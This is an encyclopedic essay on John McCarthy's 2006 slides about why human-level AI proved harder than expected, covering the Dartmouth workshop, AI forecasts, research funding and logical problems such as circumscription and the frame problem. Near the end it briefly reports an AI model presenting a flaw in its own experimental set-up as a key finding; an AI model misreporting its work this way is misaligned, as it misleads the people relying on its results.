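# John McCarthy's "Human-Level AI Is Harder Than It Seemed in 1955"

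## The 1955 proposal and the 2006 slides

"Human-Level AI Is Harder Than It Seemed in 1955" is a short set of lecture slides that the American computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 2006. McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 and helped organise the summer 1956 workshop that historians usually treat as the start of the field. In the slides, he tries to explain why, fifty years later, no machine had the general intelligence of a person.

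McCarthy (1927–2011) trained as a mathematician, earning a first degree from the California Institute of Technology in 1948 and a doctorate from Princeton in 1951. He invented Lisp, for decades the main programming language of AI research, and in 1971 he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012). Stanford Engineering's *John McCarthy* page also credits him with time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. He was a professor at Stanford from 1962 until he retired in January 2001, five years before he wrote the slides.

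McCarthy's goal throughout was human-level AI, meaning a machine able to do the intellectual tasks that people can do and, most importantly, to act on common sense in unfamiliar situations. In *From Here to Human-Level AI* he complained that many researchers had redefined their subject so that people kept doing part of the machine's job. They had settled for what he called a bounded informatic situation, where somebody has decided beforehand which facts can matter. A chess program works in such a situation because it needs only the rules and the position. But somebody planning a journey can't list in advance everything that might matter, such as a strike, a flat tyre or a sick child. By this definition, a program that beats every human at one task may be no closer to the goal.

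### What the proposal promised

By 1955 McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. He represented Dartmouth in IBM's plan to share a computer with the New England colleges, and through it he met Nathaniel Rochester, who ran IBM's information research. Rochester invited him to spend the summer at IBM. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of McCarthy (2024), he and Rochester persuaded Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky that summer to join them in proposing a workshop. Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded information theory. Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard who had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells.

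McCarthy meant the new name, "artificial intelligence", to be provocative. He and Shannon had been editing a volume of papers, *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy (1987) recalled that Shannon wanted a modest title for it to avoid seeming arrogant. Few of the papers submitted had much to do with making machines behave intelligently, which disappointed McCarthy. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, a recollection dated 30 October 2006 on his Stanford website, he wrote that he used the new phrase "to nail the flag to the mast".

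In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months to study artificial intelligence. They based the study on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer.

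The proposal then listed seven topics. On language, the four speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture, but admitted that nobody had stated the idea precisely or worked out examples. Under "neuron nets" they asked how a set of artificial nerve cells might form concepts, and reported partial results and a need for more theory. They also wanted a theory of how large a calculation must be. If a machine can check whether a proposed answer is right, it can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order, but this is inefficient, and ruling it out requires a measure of efficiency. Self-improvement and abstraction got a few lines each. On creativity, they conjectured that imaginative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by including some randomness, guided by intuition.

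The first topic on the list was computers themselves. The four conceded that the machines of the day might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions. But they held that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity"; it was that people did not know how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

The 1955 proposal gives no date for human-level AI. Its conjecture is about what is possible "in principle", and its prediction of a significant advance on at least one of several problems is modest, so there is little basis for calling it a failed forecast. The famous dated forecasts came later. In slides for a lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2022) collected several of them, including two by men who had signed the proposal. Shannon in 1961 expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years,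 and Minsky in 1967 expected people to have substantially solved the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

The evidence for what McCarthy privately hoped in 1955 is mostly his own memory. In 1987 he recalled hearing of a successful summer study on a defence topic by the Rand Corporation, a research institute, and thinking that several people working full time on AI for a summer "might make significant progress", which is close to the wording of the proposal. In the October 2006 text he went further and wrote of his "hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI", which the workshop did not fulfil. He wrote these accounts more than thirty and more than fifty years after the event, so the "seemed" in the title of the slides rests largely on recollection.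 The best evidence from the time is probably the remark about machine capacity, because if the main trouble was that nobody had yet written the right programs, the right people might plausibly make progress on it in a summer.

### Dartmouth in 1956

The Rockefeller Foundation gave the workshop half the money McCarthy and his colleagues had asked for. McCarthy had pictured the group working together on AI for two months, but the participants had their own research agendas and, he wrote in the October text, "weren't much deflected from them". They came and left at different times, and only McCarthy, Minsky and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff were there throughout.

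Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came for a few days, were in McCarthy's words the stars of the show. With Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems of propositional logic, the elementary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They compared its output with records of students working on the same kind of material. The students were supposed to manipulate strings of symbols by given rules without understanding the logic, so their task was roughly the same as the program's. Newell and Simon also showed how to store a formula in the computer as a list whose items can themselves be lists. McCarthy thought this was a great idea but disliked the programming language they had built around it, and in 1958 he proposed Lisp.

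Minsky brought an idea for a program that would prove theorems in plane geometry. Such a program can work backwards from the theorem to statements that would imply it, then to statements that would imply those, but the number of candidates multiplies at every step. Minsky proposed giving the program a diagram and having it try to prove only statements that are true in the diagram. A statement that is false in a correct diagram cannot follow from the premises, so the program can discard it without losing a proof. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where he assigned Herbert Gelernter to work on it with McCarthy as a consultant.

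McCarthy wrote that his own ideas about putting common-sense knowledge into mathematical logic were still too ill formed to present, and he did not have a paper on them for another two years.

The most impressive exhibit of the summer was a program that Newell, Shaw and Simon had developed on their own, so the collaboration can hardly be credited with it. Minsky's diagram has a better claim to be the significant advance, and Lisp owes something to what McCarthy saw at the workshop. In 2006 McCarthy judged that the workshop mattered chiefly as a symbol. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he rated its role in establishing the field above any specific result and said he had not expected this.

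### Logic and the nervous system

In the October text, McCarthy wrote that AI research had split into two approaches, perhaps even before 1956. Some researchers imitated the nervous system by building networks of simple artificial nerve cells and trying to make them learn. Others took what he called the engineering approach. They started from the problems the world presents to anyone trying to achieve goals in it, and tried to work out what a machine needs to solve them. In *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), he had treated the study of human psychology as a separate, third approach.

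McCarthy wanted more than the single-task programs that much engineering work produces. His own programme within the engineering approach, logical AI, was to state what a machine knows as sentences of mathematical logic and have it decide what to do by inference. *Programs with Common Sense*, his 1959 paper, set out this approach and described a basic program that would draw immediate conclusions from a list of premises. Suppose the premises include that the key is in the drawer, that the drawer is shut, and that opening a drawer puts its contents within reach. A machine that wants the key should be able to infer that it must open the drawer. The approach is attractive because a person can tell the machine something new by adding a sentence, but it is difficult because people know an enormous number of such things and have seldom had to say them.

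McCarthy strongly favored logic but was fairly tolerant of the other approach. In October 2006 he wrote that neither had achieved human-level AI, and he called it silly to propose that everyone abandon one and put all resources into the other. The 1955 proposal had included both. Minsky and Rochester had each worked on simulated nerve nets, which were third on the proposal's list of topics, right after language.

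### Identifying the slides

The slides are easy to confuse with other things McCarthy said and wrote in the fiftieth anniversary year. On 13 July 2006 he opened the main programme of AI@50, the anniversary conference at Dartmouth, with a talk that Dartmouth College (2006) listed as "What Was Expected, What We Did, and AI Today". Three days later, at a symposium for fellows of the AAAI, the main American scholarly society for AI, he gave "Dartmouth and Beyond", the talk recorded in Chao and Aggarwal's notes. According to the column *The elephant in the dark* (2006), he was in London on 31 August, talking to students at Imperial College about machine learning and a puzzle he had set in 1999 on how to infer a hidden reality from its appearance. The recollection on his website followed in October.

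The slides probably belong to none of these occasions. In them McCarthy criticised "the call for this symposium", meaning the organisers' announcement of their theme and invitation to submit papers. That fits the AAAI's spring symposium on what had gone wrong with AI, held from 27 to 29 March 2006, where McCarthy was an invited speaker. The contents list of AAAI's *What Went Wrong and Why* includes his title, "Did Something Go Wrong?". He objected that the organisers seemed to think things would be better if nothing had gone wrong, but had not said what would be better. For him, that would have been achieving human-level AI. He suspected that some people were merely disappointed that AI companies had not made enough money.

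The slides fit the March talk well, since it disputes its organisers' theme and measures the field against human-level AI, but the match is an inference. The slides and the talk have different titles, and the word "symposium" would also suit the fellows' meeting of 16 July. However, the July talk, "Dartmouth and Beyond", was largely a history of the workshop and its origins, which makes it a weaker match. The title of the AI@50 talk also suggests a comparison of expectation and result, but Dartmouth billed that event as a conference.

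A similar confusion surrounds the line "AI was harder than we thought", which writers often attribute to McCarthy at the fiftieth anniversary. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) credits him with it, citing a book on data analysis that Moewes and Nürnberger published in 2013, seven years after the event. The words do not appear in the notes by Chao and Aggarwal or in McCarthy's October text. He may have said them at Dartmouth, or somebody may have remembered the title of the slides and shortened it. The title is safer to quote, and it makes a narrower claim, since it is about human-level AI and names the year of the comparison.

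The slides are terse. They cover the obstacles that McCarthy had not foreseen in 1955, ideas he thought were bad, the habits of research funders, and the problems of logic and common sense that he still considered unsolved. He expanded on some of these topics elsewhere that year. Chao and Aggarwal recorded his view that individual basic research was more likely to reach human-level AI than programmes recommended by committees. In the October text, he explained why he thought logic needed extending, above all to allow nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion.

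## Why McCarthy thought the early hopes failed

The first explanation in the 2006 slides applies to forecasting in general. People estimate how long a problem will take based only on the obstacles they can see. Suppose a researcher in 1955 knew of five obstacles to human-level AI and correctly expected each to take two years. Working through them one after another, the researcher would expect to finish in ten years. But if there were fifteen more obstacles that nobody had noticed, each just as hard, the work would take forty.

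Experience may not correct such optimism quickly. If researchers see five obstacles and clear them over a decade, but five more come into view along the way, an honest forecaster will again predict ten years. Something like this happened to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that in 1962 Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, sixteen years away. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, twenty-four years away.

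The explanation gives a reason to distrust short estimates but no way to correct them, because forecasters can't count obstacles they haven't noticed. Forecasters can also guess too late if they allow separate time for several obstacles that a single discovery then removes.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, tried to reconstruct why the Dartmouth plan looked reasonable to the people who wrote it. These were experts with a record of building simple models of complicated problems and then improving them. Computers were already doing mathematics that only impressive people could do, so there was no obvious reason to think that parsing English would be much harder. Researchers had yet to notice an obstacle of the kind McCarthy had in mind, now called Moravec's paradox: abstract reasoning needs little computation, while seeing and moving, which people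 find easy, need a great deal.

The explanation in the slides fits hardware less well, because the proposal mentioned hardware limits and judged them minor. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who expected intelligence from such machines was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. The explanation leaves out that some of the trouble came from McCarthy and his co-authors misjudging a difficulty they had seen.

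Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions "very wrong", which seems harsh for such a modest text. Their explanation of the error is more useful. They argue that the Dartmouth group found it could capture part of an informal concept in a formal model, and concluded that it could capture all of it. They also warn that people unconsciously edit their memories of what they once predicted. This casts doubt on McCarthy's account, because his hopes of 1955 are known mostly from his own recollections.

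Muehlhauser cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded his Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, a goal Moravec called "then-plausible". Moravec joined the laboratory only in the 1970s, so his account is second-hand. If he was right, McCarthy stayed optimistic for at least seven years after the disappointing summer.

Others were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 42 percent expected adult human-level intelligence in machines to take more than fifty years, and only 27 percent expected it within twenty. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 but thinks later writers have exaggerated the hype. For example, Simon's famous line about machines doing any work a man can do comes from a passage where he expected people to keep their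 advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services.

### Two main reasons for one disappointment

McCarthy gave two different accounts in 2006 of why the workshop fell short. In the slides for his July talk at Dartmouth, he said the main reason was that AI had proved unexpectedly difficult. He also told a journalist that he had hoped for "a substantial dent in the problem of human-level AI", and that this didn't happen mainly because AI was a lot harder than anyone had anticipated (Bradbury 2006, *It's a no-brainer*). But in the October text, he wrote that "the main reason" was that the participants had their own research agendas and kept to them.

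These two explanations are partly compatible. The October passage follows a sentence about two months of collective work, and separate agendas explain why there was so little of it, but not why human-level AI failed to arrive over the next fifty years. If the problem had dozens of unseen obstacles, ten men would not have solved it in a summer even with a shared agenda. The July answer therefore better explains the larger failure. A year later, in the Computer History Museum interview, McCarthy simply called his hopes for the workshop "very much over optimistic".

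### The excuses

On another slide, McCarthy listed what he called excuses. One was that AI researchers, himself included, had not been clever enough. This is hard to test, since people can say it of any unsolved problem, but it fits his remark to Bradbury that people were not yet very good at understanding intelligence.

McCarthy also mentioned a shortage of money, but only to say that it was not the main problem. His early career supports this. In the oral history he recalled that he and Minsky had just decided they wanted an AI project at MIT when they met Jerome Wiesner, who ran the electronics laboratory, in the corridor. They asked him for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch. Wiesner asked whether they would also like six graduate students, whom he had promised to support but had no work for.

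McCarthy also compared AI with genetics. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists finished working out the genetic code a century later. A basic scientific problem can take that long without anyone being at fault, and a century from the Dartmouth workshop would be 2056. This is a weak argument, because he could as easily have picked nuclear fission, which went from discovery to a bomb in under seven years. Still, the comparison makes fifty years without success look unremarkable. Biologists also ignored Mendel's paper until 1900, so the essential idea was available but unused for a third of that century.

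McCarthy's more serious excuse is that the ideas were inadequate. His example is the General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon began in 1957. A person gives the program a starting state, a goal, a set of operations and a table of which operations reduce which kinds of difference. The program finds the most important difference between the present state and the goal, then looks up an operation that reduces it. If the conditions for that operation don't hold, the program makes them a new goal and applies the same procedure to it.

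Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start, so the new goal is to get it working. It needs a battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so the next goal is to contact the shop.

The procedure is general, but most of the intelligence is in the table, and a person had to write a new table for every kind of problem. By 1969 the program had handled eleven kinds of task, most of them puzzles with a few objects and fixed rules. It also had trouble when a solution required a temporary step away from the goal, such as rowing the boat back to fetch the remaining passengers. If the repair shop turns out to be closed on Sundays, a person has to add that to the description. In McCarthy's terms, the program worked only in a bounded informatic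 situation. "Inadequate" seems the right word, since later planning programs kept the method and added to it.

The last excuse is the pull of short-term applications. In the lecture abstract *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy complained about narrower definitions of AI, which he blamed on slow progress and the demand to exploit existing results. He thought students suffered most from taking these definitions seriously. In slides from March 2004, he wrote that AI became an industrial technology in the 1970s and doubted that much of the research aimed at quick payoffs was on any path to human-level AI. He added that the researchers themselves didn't claim it was.

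The history partly supports McCarthy. From the 1970s, American law pushed the military research agency ARPA (later DARPA) towards research tied to a mission. In the 1980s, companies rushed into expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job. One, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But Muehlhauser cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who thought the field turned to expert programs partly because general ones had proved so hard to build. If so, the pull of applications was as much a result of that difficulty as a cause of it. Nilsson also credited the promise of applications with keeping total funding up.

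Doug Lenat offered a rival explanation at the March symposium for which McCarthy probably wrote the slides. Lenat had led Cyc since 1984, a project in which people enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In his talk, which he published in 2008 as *The Voice of the Turtle*, he listed ten factors that had held the field back. He had committed his career to the view that people had to enter an enormous amount of everyday knowledge before a machine could learn much for itself.

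McCarthy thought the field was short of ideas. According to Chao and Aggarwal, Edward Feigenbaum called for a large shared knowledge base at the fellows' symposium that July, so that newcomers would not have to start from nothing. McCarthy replied that this "might be a fundamental mistake". Neither man foresaw that machines would learn most of this knowledge from text people had written for other purposes.

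### Committee science

McCarthy complained that committees chose which research topics to fund, a practice he called "committee science." He told the July symposium that he had never worked on a topic a committee suggested. He proposed that an agency give five-year fellowships to individual young researchers, who would work on whatever they liked, and he expected one fellow in twenty to make a breakthrough.

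Taken literally, a 5 percent chance of success per fellow means that a programme with twenty fellows has about a 36 percent chance of producing no breakthrough. With a hundred fellows, that chance falls below 1 percent. In both cases, an official who reviewed the programme after five years would find that about 95 percent of the grants had produced no breakthrough. Few agencies could defend that, which may be why McCarthy thought they needed urging.

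McCarthy had enjoyed something close to what he described. In 1962 J. C. R. Licklider, who ran computing research at ARPA, gave him a moderate grant for AI more or less on request, and a much larger contract for the Stanford laboratory followed. Later McCarthy told Licklider's successor, Ivan Sutherland, that he wanted to hire an executive officer. Sutherland agreed, saying that McCarthy was the only contractor who had never submitted a quarterly progress report.

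Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, is the obvious test of his view, and its early history fits that view well. In 2004, when most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began to fund a small programme on them under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. The institute gave modest sums and waited patiently for results.

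In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network now known as AlexNet in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. With five guesses per photograph, AlexNet was wrong on 15.3 percent of them, while the next best entry was wrong on 26.2 percent. The three had trained AlexNet in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

The match is imperfect because CIFAR has committees and Hinton was already 56 when the programme began. AlexNet also needed over a million labelled photographs, which Fei-Fei Li's group had collected with the help of thousands of paid workers, and it succeeded in a contest whose task someone else had set. Contests had worked before AlexNet. Bradbury reported that DARPA had recently paid Stanford a $2 million prize for a car that drove itself about 130 miles through the desert. McCarthy counted the car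 among successes at particular tasks, without general common sense, so it would not have changed his mind.

AlexNet also supports his view that money was not the main problem before 2006. Based on peak speeds, a Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, would have needed about three centuries to train AlexNet. A generous grant in the 1970s could have paid for more people to think about neural networks, but it could not have bought a computer fast enough for that training.

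Events after 2012 no longer support his argument. Google bought the three researchers' company within months, and the leading work moved to company laboratories with budgets far larger than any fellowship could provide.

Commercial demand, which McCarthy blamed for drawing people away from human-level AI, now pays for the most general systems anyone has built. He had good reason not to expect this from companies. IBM had sponsored early AI work, then dropped it in 1959 in what he called "a fit of stupidity". By his account, IBM was already avoiding even the word "computer" so as not to frighten customers. His fellowships look like a good way to find an idea that most of the field has written off, but they would not have paid for these systems.

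### "Maybe five years. Maybe 500 years"

McCarthy gave a range instead of a date for human-level AI: "Maybe five years. Maybe 500 years." Muehlhauser found the same range in a 1977 article, where McCarthy said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Neither end of the range had come any closer in 29 years. That would be absurd for a building project, but it makes sense if progress depends on a new idea. If a breakthrough is equally likely in any year, having waited three decades doesn't change how much longer the wait is likely to be.

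At the July conference at Dartmouth, McCarthy was more definite, calling human-level AI likely, but not assured, by 2056. His forecast fell between those of two other veterans of 1956. Oliver Selfridge did not expect machines to reach that level by 2056, while Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. McCarthy's date also fits the forecast of five to 500 years. If each doubling of the wait within that range is equally likely, the midpoint is fifty years, or 2056 when counted from 2006. On the same assumption, there was about a 30 percent chance of success by the end of 2026.

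The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge talks by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. McCarthy listed this as "Kurzweil's blunder" in his notes for the fellows' symposium. He explained in the oral history that he had read the chapter on AI in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and found it untechnical. It mainly referred to demonstrations, and he saw no sufficient basis in it for such optimism. He said that success might or might not come early, but that if it did, it would not be due to Kurzweil.

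Twenty years later, Kurzweil's date looks much more plausible than McCarthy thought. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took the language model GPT-4.5, playing a persona, for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's bet on 2029 requires a harder test, with two-hour interviews. McCarthy's criticism of the argument was fairer than his dismissal of the date, since demonstrations are poor evidence for a schedule. But Kurzweil also relied on the steady growth of computing power, which proved a better basis for prediction than McCarthy acknowledged.

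Whether human-level AI has already arrived depends on the definition. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, "says AGI [artificial general intelligence] is here". In November, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. His test was whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. That leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and, as he noted, most actual jobs.

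Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a more practical test of whether the models could do its own staff's work. In October, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The two leading models averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

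One failure by GPT-6 Astra is close to what McCarthy meant by a lack of common sense. In a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a competent junior researcher would probably have suspected the set-up.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. But the test is somewhat biased against the models, because dropping tasks they can already do keeps the average down. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually managed it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

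By McCarthy's definition, human-level AI had probably not arrived by December 2026, though the remaining gap is far smaller than it was in 2006. His shortest estimate, five years, ran out in 2011 without it. His date of 2056 now looks safe and perhaps too cautious, while Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 is still undecided.

McCarthy's 2006 forecast of "maybe five, maybe 500" years has a real weakness, which is that no outcome could strictly refute it. Only success before 2011 or failure until 2506 would fall outside the range, and even those would not strictly contradict it, because both numbers are qualified by "maybe". The forecast was still informative. McCarthy had no doubt that machines would eventually reach human-level intelligence, but he thought no existing plan would get them there, so nobody could work out a date by extending current progress. Because he included five years as a possibility,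 anyone who took him seriously in 2006 could not have assumed that there were decades left to prepare.

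## Common sense in logic, and what language models do instead

Under common sense, the 2006 slides list three unsolved problems: nonmonotonic reasoning, contexts and approximate objects. They also contain a formula about toy blocks, to the effect that a clear block moved to a clear place ends up there. The online copy of the slides cuts the formula short, but McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, wrote out the part that is missing. In that notation the whole comes to:

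clear(x, s) ∧ clear(l, s) → location(x, result(move(x, l), s)) = l

This is situation calculus, a logical notation for describing what is true in a situation and what an action changes. Here s is a situation, a snapshot of the world at an instant, x is a block, and l is a place. "Clear(x, s)" means that nothing is on x in situation s. ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". "Move(x, l)" is the action of moving x to l, and "result" gives the situation that follows when somebody does this in s. So the formula means that if x and l are both clear in s, x will be at l after somebody moves it there. The attraction of logic is that this one line holds for every block, place and situation.

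### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the block that moves, so a machine can't conclude from it that the other blocks stayed put, or even that the moved block kept its colour. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives an everyday example. If a machine is told that John woke up and then ate breakfast, it can't deduce that he is still awake unless it is also told that eating breakfast doesn't put people to sleep. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. A person can write out everything that each action leaves unchanged, but with 50 actions and 200 facts that could take nearly 10,000 sentences.

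The qualification problem concerns the conditions on the left of the arrow. A block may be clear and still not move because a child has glued it to the table. We can add the condition "and not glued down", but then the block might be too heavy, or nailed. *Circumscription* illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined a dunce who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If you exclude bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. If you give up and tell him the answer, he objects that the boat might leak.

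The ramification problem is the problem of accounting for an action's side effects. For example, putting one block on another means that the lower one is no longer clear. McCarthy handled this case by defining a place as clear when it holds only trivial objects, such as a speck of dust, so that a machine could work out what is clear from where things are. But moving a block may also pull a wire loose or wake a sleeping cat, and no definition of "clear" covers those effects.

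People manage by assuming that things are ordinary until they learn otherwise. Standard logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never invalidates a proof. If a machine had proved that the block would move and was then told about the glue, it couldn't withdraw that conclusion and would end up with a contradiction.

### Birds and penguins

In 1982 Minsky challenged the advocates of logic to express what everybody knows about which birds can fly. McCarthy replied with circumscription, his formal method for nonmonotonic reasoning, which assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. Since everything is abnormal in some way, he applied the word "abnormal", or ab, to particular aspects of a thing. McCarthy (2004) used a version with five axioms, in which ¬ means "not":

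1. ¬ab(aspect1(x)) → ¬flies(x). Things normally don't fly.
2. bird(x) → ab(aspect1(x)). Birds are exceptions to axiom 1.
3. bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x). Birds normally fly.
4. penguin(x) → ab(aspect2(x)). Penguins are exceptions to axiom 3.
5. penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect3(x)) → ¬flies(x). Penguins normally don't fly.

Ordinary logic gets almost nothing out of these, because any bird might be abnormal in aspect 2. Circumscription adds a further assumption. Write A(ab, flies) for the five axioms joined together, and ∀ for "for every". The circumscription of ab is then:

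A(ab, flies) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀flies′ [A(ab′, flies′) ∧ ∀z(ab′(z) → ab(z)) → ∀z(ab(z) ↔ ab′(z))]

The first part means that the axioms hold. The rest means that no smaller set of abnormal aspects would satisfy them, even if we changed which things fly. The birds and the penguins stay fixed.

To apply it, start with the abnormalities that the axioms force. Axiom 2 makes every bird abnormal in aspect 1, and axiom 4 makes every penguin abnormal in aspect 2. Now suppose that nothing else is abnormal and that the fliers are exactly the birds that aren't penguins. Axioms 2 and 4 hold by construction. Axiom 1 holds because nothing but birds flies, axiom 3 because every bird that isn't a penguin flies, and axiom 5 because no penguin does. The forced abnormalities are therefore enough, and since no acceptable set can leave any of them out, they form the smallest one. (McCarthy also needed an axiom stating that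 the aspects are all different.)

The abnormalities determine which things fly. Anything that isn't a bird is normal in aspect 1, so by axiom 1 it doesn't fly. A bird that isn't a penguin is normal in aspect 2, so by axiom 3 it flies. A penguin is normal in aspect 3, so by axiom 5 it doesn't fly. The things that fly are therefore the birds that are not penguins. To add ostriches, a person writes two more axioms like 4 and 5, without changing the others.

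If the machine is told only that Tweety is a bird, it still can't conclude that Tweety flies, because Tweety might be a penguin. A person can fix this by letting the set of penguins vary too, so that the machine assumes there are no penguins except those it has been told about. But if the set of birds may also vary, the machine concludes the same about birds, because axiom 2 makes every bird an abnormality. Somebody therefore has to decide what may vary. McCarthy suggested storing such decisions in a separate "policy" database, though he found the idea somewhat unsatisfactory.

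McCarthy found a worse case just before the paper was due. Suppose that things normally don't fly, that canaries normally do, and that Tweety is a canary, but no axiom makes canaries exceptions to the first rule. Then Tweety is either an abnormal thing or an abnormal canary, and counting abnormalities doesn't decide between them. A child would say that Tweety flies. McCarthy could get that answer by ranking some abnormalities above others, but he had no general rule for the ranking.

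### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, at Yale, showed how serious this was. In their example, a man is alive at the start, and someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots him. Under their axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, shooting a man with a loaded gun kills him and is abnormal with respect to his staying alive, and all facts persist except where something is abnormal. No axiom connects waiting with any change.

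In the intended story, the only abnormality is that the man's being alive doesn't persist through the shot. In a second story, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the shot does no harm. The only abnormality there is that the gun's being loaded doesn't persist through the wait. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both count as minimal. Circumscription allows only conclusions that are true in both stories, so it can't determine whether the man is dead or alive after the shot.

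Hanks and McDermott got the same two stories when they switched to Raymond Reiter's default logic and to McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic. They traced the problem to time. If you start at the beginning and assume that each step is normal, you conclude that the victim dies, but if you start at the end and first assume that the shot was normal, you have to put the abnormality in the wait.

Yoav Shoham's repair makes abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the intended story. Vladimir Lifschitz revised circumscription so that it could minimise one point at a time, in an order the user states. Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, proposed that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

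Shoham's rule works for predicting the future from the present, but can go wrong when the machine learns something about the future. Suppose there were two waits before the shot, and we hear afterwards that the man survived. The gun must have become unloaded during one of the waits, and the rule implies that it was the second, for no good reason. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, called this sort of restriction a limitation.

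Hanks and McDermott had a more basic objection, writing that "no one really wants to know what follows from circumscription axioms". Circumscription was supposed to be one simple addition to logic that would minimise things in the right way whatever the subject. With the repairs, a person first works out which story is right, then finds a criterion that selects it and writes that criterion as an axiom, so the conclusion comes entirely from the criterion.

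That seems too harsh, since a criterion that works for guns may work for thousands of other cases. In *Concepts of Logical AI*, McCarthy noted that later formalisms handled the shooting problem. But he came close to conceding the main point when he wrote in his October 2006 text that a sufficiently general way to do nonmonotonic reasoning was "still undiscovered". He added that for particular subjects, the human designer often decides which interpretations to prefer and leaves the machine only the ordinary deduction, which makes the system less general.

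### Holmes, Everest and the missionaries

The problem of contexts arises because most sentences are true only in some contexts. Holmes was a judge in American legal history and a detective in Conan Doyle's stories. A machine that stores both facts without their contexts may conclude that a Supreme Court justice lived in Baker Street. McCarthy's solution was to treat contexts as objects that logical formulas can refer to. He wrote ist(c, p) for "p is true in context c", so a machine can record that Holmes is a judge in one context and a detective in another.

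This lets a machine reason from one context to another. In the 2004 slides, the Holmes of legal history is the son of the Holmes of literary history, who was a poet. In a more practical example, the price of an aircraft engine in an air force's database equals its price in the manufacturer's database plus the price of the spare parts, because the two organisations mean different things by "price". McCarthy regretted that the approach hadn't been popular.

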